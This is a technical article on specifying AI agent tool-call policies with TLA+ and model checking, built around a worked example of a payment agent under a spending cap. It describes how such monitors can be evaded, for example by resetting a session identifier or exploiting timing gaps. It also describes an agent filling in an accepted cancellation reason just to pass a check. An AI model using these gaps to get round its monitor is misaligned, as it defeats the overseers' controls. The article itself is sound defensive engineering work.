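# Specifying what AI agents may do with state machines and model checking

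## What an agent specification describes and what a model checker proves

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop and that calls tools to do things like send a payment, run a command or change a file. A formal specification of an agent describes, in mathematical notation, which situations can arise, which steps lead from one to the next, and which rules must always hold. A model checker is a program that searches all of those situations for a broken rule. Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers work at once and any of them can fail, have debugged their designs this way since the 1990s. Researchers and companies are now trying the same method on agents. Engineers can describe exactly what the ordinary software around a language model allows, even though nobody can list in advance what the model will write.

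### The loop, and the place for a monitor

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the language model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as running the command `ls`. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

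The model's output is only text until the software acts on it. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) bases its approach to safety on this fact. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), wants a deterministic layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. Such a layer is called a monitor, and it checks each requested tool call against a policy before allowing or blocking it. Brooker puts the monitor at a gateway that is the only network route out of the environment where the agent runs. It has to be the only route, because otherwise calls could bypass the monitor. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from outside servers must provide their own guardrails.

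Brooker's example of a policy is that a refund may not exceed the purchase price and that each order gets at most one refund. A monitor that knows the price can check the amount by looking at a single call. To enforce the limit of one refund, it must also record earlier refunds, because the same call is allowed the first time and forbidden the second. A state machine is a systematic way to specify what the monitor must store.

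### A door and a motor

Take a machine whose door must not open while its motor runs. Two variables describe it, `door` and `motor`, and a state is a value for each of them. *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search* (2024) lists what an engineer has to supply: the variables, their initial values, the actions that change them, and the invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state. For the machine, in the specification language TLA+, that comes to a few lines:

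```
Init  == door = "closed" /\ motor = "off"

Open  == door = "closed" /\ motor = "off" /\ door' = "open"   /\ motor' = motor
Close == door = "open"                    /\ door' = "closed" /\ motor' = motor
Start == door = "closed" /\ motor = "off" /\ motor' = "on"    /\ door' = door
Stop  == motor = "on"                     /\ motor' = "off"   /\ door' = door

Next  == Open \/ Close \/ Start \/ Stop
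Safe  == ~(door = "open" /\ motor = "on")
```

The sign `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `~` means "not", and a prime marks the value of a variable in the next state. The conditions without a prime are the action's guard, and the action can happen only if they hold. `Next` allows any of the four actions whose guard holds. A trace is a sequence of states that these rules permit, such as (closed, off), (closed, on), (closed, off), (open, off). `Safe` is the invariant.

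An invariant is the simplest kind of safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a statement that something required eventually happens, for instance that the door opens at some point after a person asks for it. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that stops simply repeats its last state) and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. $P$ is a safety property if every execution $\sigma$ that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the damage:

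$$\sigma \not\models P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \not\models P$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$ and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \models P$$

No finite trace refutes the liveness property, because the door may still open however long the person has waited. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "the door stays shut until the motor stops, and the motor does stop," the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property.

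Safety properties alone are easy to satisfy. A system that does nothing satisfies all of them, as the formal-methods newsletter Computer Things points out, and so does a monitor that blocks every tool call.

### How the search works

Suppose the designer forgot the condition `motor = "off"` in `Open`. An explicit-state checker, which stores states one by one, finds the mistake by searching the states the system can reach. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes the procedure for TLC, the standard checker for TLA+. The checker keeps a set of states it has seen and a queue of states whose successors it has yet to examine.

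1. The initial state, closed and off, goes into both.
2. The checker takes it from the queue and tries every action. `Open` leads to open and off, `Start` to closed and on. Both states are new and both satisfy the invariant, so both join the set and the queue, each with a pointer back to the state it came from.
3. It takes open and off. Only `Close` can happen, and that leads back to a state in the set.
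4. It takes closed and on. `Stop` leads back again, but the faulty `Open` leads to open and on, which violates `Safe`. The checker follows the pointers back and prints the counterexample: closed and off, closed and on, open and on.

Because the queue is first in, first out, the search checks states in order of their distance from the start, so the first violation it finds is at the end of a shortest path. (Yu and colleagues guarantee this only when TLC runs a single worker thread.) With the forgotten condition restored, the queue is empty after three states. The machine can keep opening, closing, starting and stopping forever, but the result covers all of these infinite executions because they visit only those three states.

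TLC also reports a deadlock when it finds a state with no successor. To save space, it stores 64-bit fingerprints of the states it has seen instead of the states themselves, so there is a remote chance that two states share a fingerprint and TLC skips one of them. A larger limitation is the number of states, which tends to multiply with every variable (state-space explosion) and is infinite for many specifications. The engineer therefore picks a finite instance, say three processors with message queues of at most three messages, and TLC checks it exhaustively. Sometimes the instance has to be tiny. For one specification of the Alpha processor's memory, Yu and colleagues could exhaustively check only a model with two processors and one request each, though they still found an error. Checking three processors also doesn't establish that four behave the same way, so the engineer has to argue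 that separately.

### TLA+ and the reasons for using it

Leslie Lamport designed TLA+ to express the behaviour of concurrent systems in ordinary set theory and logic. A whole specification is one formula, usually of the form

$$\mathit{Init} \land \Box[\mathit{Next}]_{\mathit{vars}}$$

The specification is true of exactly those executions that begin in a state satisfying `Init` and in which each step either satisfies `Next` or leaves all variables unchanged. Engineers who dislike the notation can write in PlusCal, which resembles a programming language and translates automatically into TLA+. Lamport did not design TLA+ with a model checker in mind. In a note on the 1999 paper by Yu and colleagues, Lamport recalls warning Yu that writing one would be impossible.

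Designers of distributed systems adopted state machines and model checking because testing easily misses errors that depend on the order of steps. Suppose the door controller checks the motor in one step and releases the latch in the next. If an operator presses start between those steps, the door opens while the motor is running, even though the controller and the operator both followed their instructions. A tester will see this error only if the operator presses start at that moment during a test. The number of possible orders grows quickly, since two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such processes in more than five trillion.

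*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes an engineer who had tested the fault tolerance of the database DynamoDB extensively, with simulated network failures and long stress runs, and had also written informal proofs. The model checker TLC then found a bug that could lose data, and the shortest trace leading to it was 35 steps long. Design reviews and code reviews had missed it too. The paper's general explanation is that people are bad at estimating how rare "extremely rare" combinations of events are in a system that handles millions of requests a second.

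Several other tools are similar to TLC. SPIN checks models of concurrent programs, written in its own language Promela, against formulas about how the programs behave over time. Alloy describes systems through sets and relations, and the AWS engineers admired it but found it too limited for rich data structures. P describes a system as state machines that send each other messages, in a language close to ordinary code. Apalache, the subject of *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic*, also reads TLA+, but it passes logical constraints to a solver instead of listing states one at a time. PRISM takes a probabilistic model written by the user and computes how likely the system is to reach a given state, as *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) explains.

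### The language model as a process that may propose anything

An agent could control the machine with four tools: open the door, close it, start the motor and stop it. The specification needs almost nothing about the language model, because `Next` already leaves open which action comes next and the checker tries them all. The specification therefore treats the language model as a nondeterministic process that may propose any tool call at any step, and the guards become the policy that the monitor applies to each proposal. In ten rounds the agent can make 1,048,576 different sequences of proposals, but the checker visits only three states, because a blocked call changes nothing and a permitted call always leads to one of those three.

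The technique is much older than AI agents. Diffblue's *CProver manual*, for a family of tools that check C programs, gives the standard treatment of keyboard input, which is to let the character be anything wherever the program reads one. *Adversarial Nondeterminism* (2021), an issue of Computer Things, compares the technique to testing a noughts-and-crosses program against an opponent who tries every move instead of choosing one. After the program's first move, the opponent draws each of the eight possible replies on a separate board, collects the program's eight answers, and draws the six possible next replies to each. The program has a bug if it loses on any board, so the test doesn't depend on the opponent's skill.

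Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, apply this to teams of agents that share resources and send each other messages. Where an agent may approve a draft or ask for revisions, their PlusCal code includes both options in an `either`/`or`. TLC checks each option with every order in which the other agents might act, even if a given language model would nearly always approve. Across their 48 tasks, the largest specification had 7.7 million distinct states, and no check took more than a minute. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes a smaller protocol between a sender, an observer, an agent and a program that may exit between any two steps. Without the protocol's rules, TLC found violations of five out of seven properties. With them it found none, and the check also confirmed that useful moves, such as replying to a live program, stayed reachable, so the protocol isn't safe merely because it blocks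 everything. Tests on real processes, with no language model involved, reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders of events when the relevant rule was missing.

Worst-case analysis doesn't require probabilities. *Five Kinds of Nondeterminism* (2025), also from Computer Things, treats a crash with probability 0.0001% and one with probability 50% as the same line in the specification, because both are possible. Computing how probable a violation is may seem more appropriate for language models, since they are random, not malicious. PRISM could do that if given the probabilities, but reliable ones are hard to get for an agent. An agent reads documents, web pages and messages, and anyone who can plant instructions in them can change the probabilities, so a frequency from last month's logs may not hold under attack.

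*Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* describes, from a security engineer's perspective, a drawback of assuming that the language model can output anything. Some counterexamples will rest on outputs that no real model would produce, and it is hard to tell a genuine design flaw from one that exists only because of the assumption. For irreversible actions such as payments, the assumption still seems worth making, since the usual repair is one more guard in the policy. The case for it is weaker where a blocked call does more harm than a rare mistake.

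*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, raises a more basic doubt. It judges exhaustive checking of long, open-ended tasks infeasible, because a language model picks from about 100,000 tokens at each step and the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. This is right for a specification whose states contain the text. The door specification contains no text, so it treats every way of asking to open the door as the same action. A rule such as "at most one refund per order" needs only one yes-or-no variable per order, however long the conversation. But without the text, the engineer can't specify rules that depend on its meaning, such as a ban on misleading a customer, unless other software first reduces the text to a variable.

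Liveness is harder to guarantee, because no policy can force the agent to finish a task. A process that may propose anything may also never propose anything useful, like the user in *Five Kinds of Nondeterminism* who walks away from a yes-or-no dialogue without choosing either. A liveness property can hold only if we assume that the model eventually proposes the right call, which depends on how good the model is. Brooker likewise says that prompting and context management help an agent succeed, while the layer outside the agent supplies the safety.

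### What the result covers

When TLC finishes without finding a violation, no sequence of proposals within the chosen bounds, however foolish or hostile, can make the specified software break a specified rule. The agent may still refund the wrong customer or write a worthless report. Xia and colleagues therefore exclude task semantics and output quality from their checks. Only the agent's judgement determines what it does among the permitted actions, so it matters a great deal which actions the policy permits.

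A monitor can apply a policy correctly and still allow an action that the policy should have forbidden. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a monitor designed to block violations even when the agent proposes them deliberately. In its running example, the agent must clean a report by removing its confidential fields, then send the rest to Alice once. One rule requires the text of the message to come out of the cleaning step. An agent that cleans an attacker's document instead satisfies this rule and uses up a permission meant for the real report. Preventing this requires another rule about what goes into the cleaning step, and someone has to think of that rule first.

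TLC checks the specification but not the program, so it cannot show that the code follows the rules. In *TraceFix*, the runtime monitor checks that each message uses a declared channel, but it does not enforce the order of steps that TLC verified. Deadlocks still occurred in 8.8% of the monitored runs, although TLC had found the protocols free of deadlock. The missing property was refinement, which means that every behaviour of the code corresponds to a behaviour the specification allows.

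Safety also depends on whether the formal states match reality. The variable `motor` can read "off" while the blade is still spinning down, and then the blade can injure someone even though every proof about the door remains valid. That "off" means "standing still" is an environment assumption, a condition outside the software that the specification relies on. Agents depend on many of these. In the example from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, the monitor relies on a directory for Alice's address. If an attacker has compromised the directory, the monitor can work correctly and still approve sending the report to the wrong person.

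## Writing and checking a specification for a payment agent

An agent that may send at most $5,000 from a customer's account requests three transfers of $2,000 each, possibly all at once, and a monitor has to stop one. AWS worked through this case when it released Dogwood, a policy language for agents' tool calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that a rule that adds up the responses lets all three transfers through, because none has settled when the requests arrive, while a rule that adds up the requests stops the third. The two policies differ by one word and both look right, so rereading them doesn't help much in finding the faulty one. The case is small enough to specify in full and to count by hand.

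### The specification

```
EXTENDS Integers, FiniteSets
CONSTANTS Transfers, Amount, Cap
VARIABLE status

Money(S)   == Amount * Cardinality({t \in Transfers : status[t] \in S})
Permitted  == Money({"settled"}) + Amount <= Cap

Init       == status = [t \in Transfers |-> "idle"]

Request(t) == /\ status[t] = "idle"
              /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![t] =
                              IF Permitted THEN "pending" ELSE "refused"]
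Settle(t)  == /\ status[t] = "pending"
              /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![t] = "settled"]

Next       == \E t \in Transfers : Request(t) \/ Settle(t)
Spec       == Init /\ [][Next]_status

CapHolds   == Money({"settled"}) <= Cap
```

The first line loads arithmetic and a way to count the members of a set. The engineer fills in the constants before each run, here with three transfers and the numbers 2000 and 5000. The only variable, `status`, assigns each transfer one of four words. A transfer is idle until the agent asks for it, pending once the monitor has permitted it, settled once the bank has moved the money, and refused if the monitor turns it down.

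`Money(S)` counts the transfers whose status is in the set `S` and multiplies that count by the amount. `Permitted` is the policy. This first version, Rule 1, permits a request if the settled money plus the new amount is within the cap. `Init` makes every transfer idle. In `Request(t)`, the agent requests transfer `t` and the monitor responds in the same step. The first line of `Request(t)` is the guard, and the second changes only the status of `t`. `Settle(t)` is the bank's step. `Next` uses `\E` ("there is") to let any one transfer take one step. `Spec` combines the starting state with the allowed steps, and `CapHolds` is the invariant.

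When every transfer is settled or refused, no further action is possible. TLC would report that as a deadlock, so the engineer turns the deadlock check off for this model.

### Thirty states, one of them bad

Three transfers with four statuses each give 4³ = 64 conceivable states, and 30 of them are reachable under Rule 1. While the monitor has refused nothing, each transfer is idle, pending or settled, and all 3³ = 27 combinations can occur because the agent can request as many transfers as it likes before the bank settles any. The monitor refuses a transfer only once $4,000 has settled, so when one transfer is refused, the other two have settled. Any of the three can be refused, which adds 3 states.

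Only the state where all three transfers have settled breaks the cap, with $6,000 settled. The shortest path TLC finds to that state has six actions, for instance three requests and then three settlements.

A simple test script that waits for each transfer to settle before sending the next would miss this flaw. The settled total rises to $2,000 and then $4,000, and the monitor refuses the third transfer, as the policy's author intended. But the steps can occur in 90 different orders from the start until no further step is possible. Of these, 72 break the cap, and the script tries only 6 of the other 18.

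Rule 2 counts money from the moment the monitor permits a request, and it needs a change to one line:

```
Permitted  == Money({"pending", "settled"}) + Amount <= Cap
```

At most two of the three transfers can now be pending or settled. There is 1 state in which all three are idle. There are 3 × 2 = 6 states in which one transfer is pending or settled and the other two are idle, since it can be any of the three and have either status. With two transfers pending or settled, there are 3 × 4 = 12 states in which the third is idle and another 12 in which the monitor has refused it. TLC finds no violation in any of these 31 states.

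The same error can occur in rules that don't involve sums. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to make an approval good for a single transfer by having the monitor permit a transfer only if none has completed since the latest approval. If an agent requested a second transfer before the first completed, the monitor would permit both. Checking for requested transfers instead of completed ones doesn't work, because the monitor includes the current request in the history it examines, so every transfer would block itself. The fix is easy to write in a state machine, because the step that permits a transfer can also mark the approval as used.

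### What the state has to record

Banks sometimes reject transfers. To cover this, the engineer adds a fifth status, `failed`, and an action `Fail(t)` that changes a transfer from pending to failed. Rule 2 counts every request the monitor ever permitted, so its total includes failed transfers. If the first transfer fails and the second settles, only $2,000 has left the account, and a third transfer would bring the total to $4,000. Under Rule 2 the total is still $6,000, so the monitor refuses a harmless transfer. TLC finds no error because `CapHolds` doesn't cover refusals.

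Rule 3 counts only pending and settled money, so the monitor permits that third transfer. The model now has 83 reachable states, and the cap holds in all of them.

This depends on what "failed" means. Suppose the bank doesn't answer within 30 seconds and the software records the transfer as failed, but the bank received it and will carry it out later. We can model this by adding an action that moves a transfer from failed to settled. TLC then finds a violation after seven actions. The agent requests the first transfer, which times out. It then requests the second and third, Rule 3 permits both, and all three settle.

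Rule 3 goes wrong because it uses one word for both a final rejection, after which the money can no longer move, and a timeout, after which it still can. Two histories must lead to different states whenever the policy would have to treat them differently later. The simplest solution here is to leave the state unchanged after a timeout, so that a transfer stays pending until the bank confirms that it will never settle. The drawback is that a bank that never responds can tie up the customer's allowance indefinitely.

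AWS's event log records an `error` event both when the tool returns an error and when a policy denies the request. A rule that subtracted all errors from all requests would therefore give back money for denied calls, which never reserved any. In *Review request*, Farokhi (2026) asked TLA+ users about a related problem, in which an agent crashes and restarts from a saved copy of its data. One proposed property is that recovery may never erase an acknowledged outside effect, and that any correction must appear as a separate compensating action. A refund in the payment model would therefore be a new transfer in the other direction, not a settled transfer returned to idle.

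The engineer can use the same test to decide what to leave out. The specification omits the payee's name, the agent's reasons and the order of the requests because they make no difference to the cap. Deciding whether to omit time is harder. AWS's sample budget rule adds up the requests of the last five minutes. If transfers can take longer than that to settle, an agent with a $5,000 cap could request $4,000, wait until that amount drops out of the window, and request $4,000 more. All $8,000 could then settle within the same minute, which a specification without a clock can't show.

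### How much to put into one step

In `Request`, the monitor both reads the total and records the new transfer. Modeling these as one action hides an error if a second request can arrive between them. If the engineer splits `Request` into a step that checks the total and a step that records the result, Rule 2 fails after nine actions, because all three transfers can pass the check while the total is still zero.

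The single step is therefore justified only if the monitor handles one request at a time. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), the AWS monitor runs at most one authorization request at a time in each session. An engineer whose monitor runs on several servers with a shared database would have to make sure it does the same, or model the steps separately.

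`Settle` also combines two events, the bank moving the money and the monitor learning about it. According to AWS's documentation, the log records a response shortly after the call completes. Under Rule 1, this gap is dangerous even for an agent that waits for each transfer. The bank may have settled $4,000 while the monitor has recorded only $2,000, so the monitor permits a third transfer. Under Rule 2, the gap is harmless because a transfer counts the same before and after it settles. Engineers can generally merge two events if nothing anyone else does between them would change the result. Splitting every step to be safe adds statuses, and the number of states grows quickly with them.

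### Separating the monitor from the world

Three parties act in this model. The agent proposes transfers, the monitor decides on them, and the bank settles them or doesn't. The engineer controls only the monitor. Wayne, in *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+*, calls the controlled part the machine and everything else the world. Wayne's example is a controller that nudges a number towards the range from 2 to 4, while the world may at any moment set it to anything from 0 to 10. No controller can guarantee that the number stays in range once it gets there. So Wayne asks only that the machine's own steps never push it out:

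$$\Box[\mathit{Machine} \land \mathit{Safe} \Rightarrow \mathit{Safe}']_x$$

Applied directly to the payment agent, this pattern clears Rule 1 of blame. The monitor never moves any money. The step that takes the settled total from $4,000 to $6,000 belongs to the bank, even though the monitor made it possible by permitting the third transfer. The property has to be about the money that the monitor has committed:

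```
Committed   == Money({"pending", "settled"})
MonitorSafe == [][(\E t \in Transfers : Request(t)) /\ Committed <= Cap
                     => Committed' <= Cap]_status
```

Under Rule 1, TLC now reports a violation after three requests, at the decision that caused the problem. Checking both properties also helps locate faults. If a failed transfer can settle late, Rule 3 satisfies `MonitorSafe` but violates `CapHolds`, which means the monitor's decision was correct given the information it had, and the mistake is in an assumption about the bank.

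Wayne models an adversary as a participant who can do everything an honest one can, and more. For the three transfers, the specification needs no separate attacker because the agent can already request any of them at any time. But TLC tries only the kinds of step the engineer has written down. In AWS's system, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a limit on the number of calls therefore applies within each session, not across all of a caller's sessions. To model this, the engineer stores the monitor's running total in a separate variable and adds an action that resets it to zero. Rule 2 then breaks after seven actions: two requests, a new session, a third request and three settlements. Without the extra action, TLC would have reported no violation, even though any caller can get around the monitor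 by changing the session identifier.

### Requiring progress

`CapHolds` and `MonitorSafe` would both hold if the bank never settled anything. A useful liveness property is that every pending transfer eventually gets an outcome:

```
Resolved == \A t \in Transfers :
              (status[t] = "pending") ~> (status[t] \in {"settled", "failed"})
```

The sign `\A` means "for all" and `~>` means "leads to". So far TLC rejects this property. Its counterexample has the agent request a transfer, after which nothing ever happens again, because `[Next]_status` also allows steps that change nothing. To rule this out, the engineer adds a fairness assumption to `Spec`:

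```
Fair == \A t \in Transfers : WF_status(Settle(t) \/ Fail(t))
```

`WF` stands for weak fairness, which requires that an action eventually happens if it remains possible from some moment on. The property holds with `Fair`.

The assumption `Fair` covers only the bank's steps, and the engineer can compare it with the bank's terms of service. If the bank is allowed to leave a transfer unanswered forever, the assumption is false. `WF_status(Next)` would be shorter, but it would also assume that the agent eventually requests every transfer, which nobody can promise of a language model.

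Fairness can also take options away from an attacker by accident. In another of Wayne's models, nodes arranged in a ring pass on a signal. If fairness applies to their steps, the signal reaches every node even when all of them are attackers, because attackers in the model have no way to stay silent.

### Specifications that pass for the wrong reason

If the engineer misspells `"idle"` in the guard of `Request`, the model has only one state, and `CapHolds` is true in it. Such a passing check is called vacuous. Realistic policies can have the same fault. AWS's documentation describes a cool-down rule that forbids a transfer if another one completed within the last minute. If the author writes "requested" where the rule needs "completed", each transfer matches its own request and the monitor forbids them all. The model then has eight states, with each transfer either idle or refused, and TLC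 finds no violation.

The number of states that TLC prints is a first warning, if the engineer has made even a rough estimate beforehand. A better test is to give TLC an invariant that ought to be false:

```
NeverTwoPaid  == Money({"settled"}) < 2 * Amount
NeverRecovers == ~(Money({"failed"})  = Amount /\
                   Money({"settled"}) = 2 * Amount)
```

The engineer hopes TLC will find a counterexample to each of these invariants, because a counterexample is a run in which something useful happens. Under the faulty cool-down rule, TLC can't find one for `NeverTwoPaid`. The second invariant rules out a state where one transfer has failed and the other two have settled. Under Rule 3, TLC refutes it with a run of six actions. Under Rule 2, TLC finds no counterexample, which reveals a needless refusal that checking `CapHolds` couldn't reveal.

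Such checks should run one at a time, because TLC normally stops at the first violation. *AgentRFC* (2026), which tests protocols for communication between agents, uses a separate TLC configuration for each of its 11 invariants, so it gets a counterexample for every one that fails.

A property of the form "if A, then B" is vacuous when A can never be true. Wayne made this mistake with the controller when he checked that the number eventually stays in range if the world interferes only finitely often. The property held, but Markus Kuppe, the head developer of TLC, noticed that its condition could never be true. The world's action could set the number to any value, so every step of the machine also counted as a step of the world. The world could therefore stop acting only if the machine stopped too, which the fairness assumption forbade. An engineer can test for this by replacing the conclusion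 with `FALSE`. If the property still holds, it was vacuous.

Another kind of empty property restates an action. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines a specification that a language model had written by March 2026. One action records that the software has detected a malicious payload and sets the decision to "block". The property checks that the decision is "block" after a detection, so only a mistake in writing that action could violate it. The article reports properties like this in almost every AI-written specification, and says that Claude didn't produce a good liveness property even with explicit instructions. Models have improved a lot since then. *TLAPS-Bench* (November 2026) describes coding agents that propose an invariant, run a model checker and use the counterexample to refine it. But those agents start from a target property that somebody has already chosen, and the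 article found language models bad at choosing one.

It helps to define properties by outcomes in the world instead of by the totals the policy keeps. An example rule from AWS is meant to limit an investment agent to $60,000 of trades per session, but as printed, it adds up the `cost` field of requests for market prices and ignores the amounts of the trades. An invariant that used the same sum would pass despite this error, while one that added up completed trades would fail once TLC tried enough trades to exceed the limit.

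### Too many states

Ten transfers with four statuses have up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 states. TLC can search that many, but twenty transfers have up to about a trillion. Under Rule 2, only 46,101 of the ten-transfer states are reachable: 1 with everything idle, 20 with one transfer under way, and 45 × 4 × 2⁸ = 46,080 with two under way and each of the other eight either idle or refused. Other variables can add far more states than statuses do. If each transfer could be for any whole number of dollars up to 5,000, three transfers would have 125 billion combinations of amounts before the agent did anything.

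The usual first remedy is to keep the model small. Helwer (2022), in *Where is the code for the state space traversal algorithm in TLC?*, recommends sets of three elements, or five at most, and advises against recording the order of operations. Learn TLA+'s *Optimizing Model Checking* suggests checking a small configuration first and running a larger one only after the small one passes. The engineer can also limit how far TLC explores by setting a state constraint. According to *Advanced Options Page*, part of the help for TLC's graphical interface, the constraint `len < 3` essentially limits the search to states reachable through states where `len` is below 3.

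If a model is too small, checking it can miss a violation. With only two transfers of $2,000, the agent can't spend more than $4,000, so Rule 1 passes. Computer Things calls a simplification safe if it never turns a failing model into a passing one. By that definition, going from three transfers to two is unsafe, because three is the smallest number whose total exceeds the cap. An engineer should be able to give a similar reason for any bound they choose.

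The three transfers are interchangeable, so a state in which only the first has settled is equivalent to one in which only the second has. If the engineer declares `Transfers` a symmetry set, TLC examines only one state from each group of equivalent states. This symmetry reduction leaves 11 of the 30 states under Rule 1 and 9 of the 31 under Rule 2. For ten transfers under Rule 2, it leaves 30 of 46,101, because only the number of transfers with each status matters. Learn TLA+ gives a rough rule that a symmetry set of *n* elements cuts the number of states by a factor of about *n*!, the number of ways to order the elements. For the ten transfers, the factor is about 1,500, far below 10! = 3,628,800, because most states contain many transfers with the same status.

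The engineer has to make sure that the symmetry is real, because TLC does not check it, as *Model Values and Symmetry* warns. Suppose the transfers were for $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000. With two of them settled and one idle, the settled total is $5,000 if the idle one is for $2,000, but $6,000 if it is for $1,000. TLC would treat these two states as equivalent, so it could examine the one within the cap and skip the one that exceeds it. Symmetry can also make TLC miss violations of liveness properties, so the engineer has to check `Resolved` in a run without it. Even a real symmetry may not reduce the number of states if the engineer declares only half of it. Vanlightly (2024), in *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+*, gives a model in which every node owns a counter. Declaring only the nodes or only the counters symmetric left the number of states unchanged, while declaring both reduced it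 to 15.

Symbolic checking with Apalache is another remedy, because its solver can treat the amount of a transfer as an unknown integer instead of trying 5,000 values in turn. The search is then limited by the number of steps it covers. A search that stopped after five actions would miss every violation of Rule 1, because the shortest takes six.

### Beyond the bounds

TLC's result for Rule 2 covers three transfers of $2,000 under a cap of $5,000, but not eleven transfers or transfers of different sizes. *TLAPS-Bench* describes agents that cover such cases by writing proofs for TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+. The agents need an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after any step from any state where it holds.

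`CapHolds` isn't inductive. Consider two settled transfers and one pending. The settled total is $4,000, within the cap, and the next settlement breaks it. Rule 2 never allows that state to arise, but `CapHolds` alone doesn't exclude it. A model checker can find such a state if the engineer starts it from every state that satisfies the proposed invariant instead of from `Init`. The counterexample suggests a stronger invariant:

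$$\mathit{Committed} \le \mathit{Cap}$$

The committed money starts at zero. A request adds to it only if Rule 2 permits the transfer, which requires the new total to be within the cap. A refusal changes nothing. A settlement moves money from pending to settled without changing their sum. So the committed money never exceeds the cap, and neither does the settled money, which is part of it. The argument works for any number of transfers and, if `Money` adds up individual amounts, for transfers of any size.

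It also extends to Rule 3 and failed transfers, since a failure only reduces the committed money. It fails only when a transfer that the software has recorded as failed settles late, because that adds to the committed money without a decision by the monitor. The engineer has to find out outside TLA+ whether the bank ever does this.

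## Turning written rules into formal ones

The $5,000 cap on the payment agent was almost a formula already. But most of the rules companies want agents to follow are written in prose, in refund policies, security standards and system prompts (the standing instructions a language model receives with every request). Before a monitor can apply such a rule, someone has to decide what each sentence means for a tool call.

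### From a clause to a formula

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns written rules into formulas for three sets of benchmark tasks: airline customer service, retail customer service, and a mixture of office and programming work. A language model drafted the formulas from the policy documents and the tool definitions. The researchers then checked the drafts and wrote the missing formulas by hand.

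The engineer starts by listing the tools and their fields, because the formulas can refer only to these. The airline agent has fifteen tools, including tools to look up a reservation, cancel it and check whether any flight has already been flown. Without the last one, a monitor with access only to tool calls could not enforce a rule about flown flights.

Next, the engineer sorts the clauses by what it takes to check them. A rule that every email needs a subject line can be checked by looking at a single call. The retailer's rule that the agent must authenticate a customer before changing anything requires the history of earlier calls. So does the airline's rule that a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which stops the agent from inventing a figure. Rules that require a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it, are liveness properties, and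 a monitor can check them only when the task ends. Tool calls don't show whether the agent was polite, so a politeness rule needs some other safeguard.

Many clauses are only partly checkable. The retailer accepts two reasons for cancelling an order, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake". Software can check that the call contains one of these phrases, but the call doesn't show whether the customer gave that reason. The agent could fill in either phrase just to pass the check.

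Then comes the translation. Take the clause "cancel only if no flight has been flown". The words "only if" make the check a condition for cancelling, without obliging the agent to cancel whenever the check succeeds. He and colleagues write such rules as formulas over a trace, which here is the list of tool calls so far, with their arguments and results:

$$\forall c{:}\,\mathit{Cancel}\;\;\exists k{:}\,\mathit{NoFlown}:\quad k \prec c \;\land\; k.\mathit{rid} = c.\mathit{rid} \;\land\; k.\mathit{result} = \mathit{true}$$

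In words, every cancellation $c$ needs a check $k$ that came earlier ($\prec$), concerned the same reservation and confirmed that no flight had been flown. Without the first condition, the agent could cancel and check afterwards. Without the second, a check on one reservation would let the agent cancel another. Without the third, the agent could cancel after learning that a flight had been flown.

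In the benchmark, the checking tool takes a list of flights instead of a reservation number. The full formula therefore also requires that the agent looked up the reservation earlier and that it checked the flights the lookup returned. Otherwise the agent could clear one reservation by checking the flights of another.

The formula still has a gap. Suppose the agent checks a reservation in the morning and no flight has been flown. The first flight takes off, a second check reports this, and the agent cancels anyway. The morning check satisfies the formula. The gap is easier to notice in a state machine, where a variable `cleared` holds the reservations that the agent may cancel:

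```
Check(r, ok) == cleared' = IF ok THEN cleared \union {r} ELSE cleared \ {r}
Cancel(r)    == r \in cleared /\ cleared' = cleared
```

A successful check adds the reservation to the set, and a failed one removes it. The formula corresponds to a machine in which a failed check changes nothing. Whoever writes `Check` has to put something after `ELSE`, and so has to think about what happens when a check fails. Neither version covers a flight that takes off between the last check and the cancellation.

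Finally, He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause and confirmed that every rule about changing data had at least one formula if tool calls could reveal a violation of that rule. This step finds missing formulas but doesn't detect wrong ones.

The procedure took a few hours for each set of tasks, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the model's drafts. That is little work for rules that apply to every task in the domain. It produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the retailer and 41 for the third set. While auditing their experimental results, the researchers corrected formulas that misstated the policy and added missing ones. A few errors may remain. An example plan in the paper lets insured passengers cancel only for reasons of health or weather, but the formula, as printed, accepts any insured reservation. The experiments count violations of these same formulas,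 so the count wouldn't reveal such a mistake.

### How well language models translate

Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck. Their main evidence is that language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a planning language. Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), and they are older and apply more narrowly than they first appear to.

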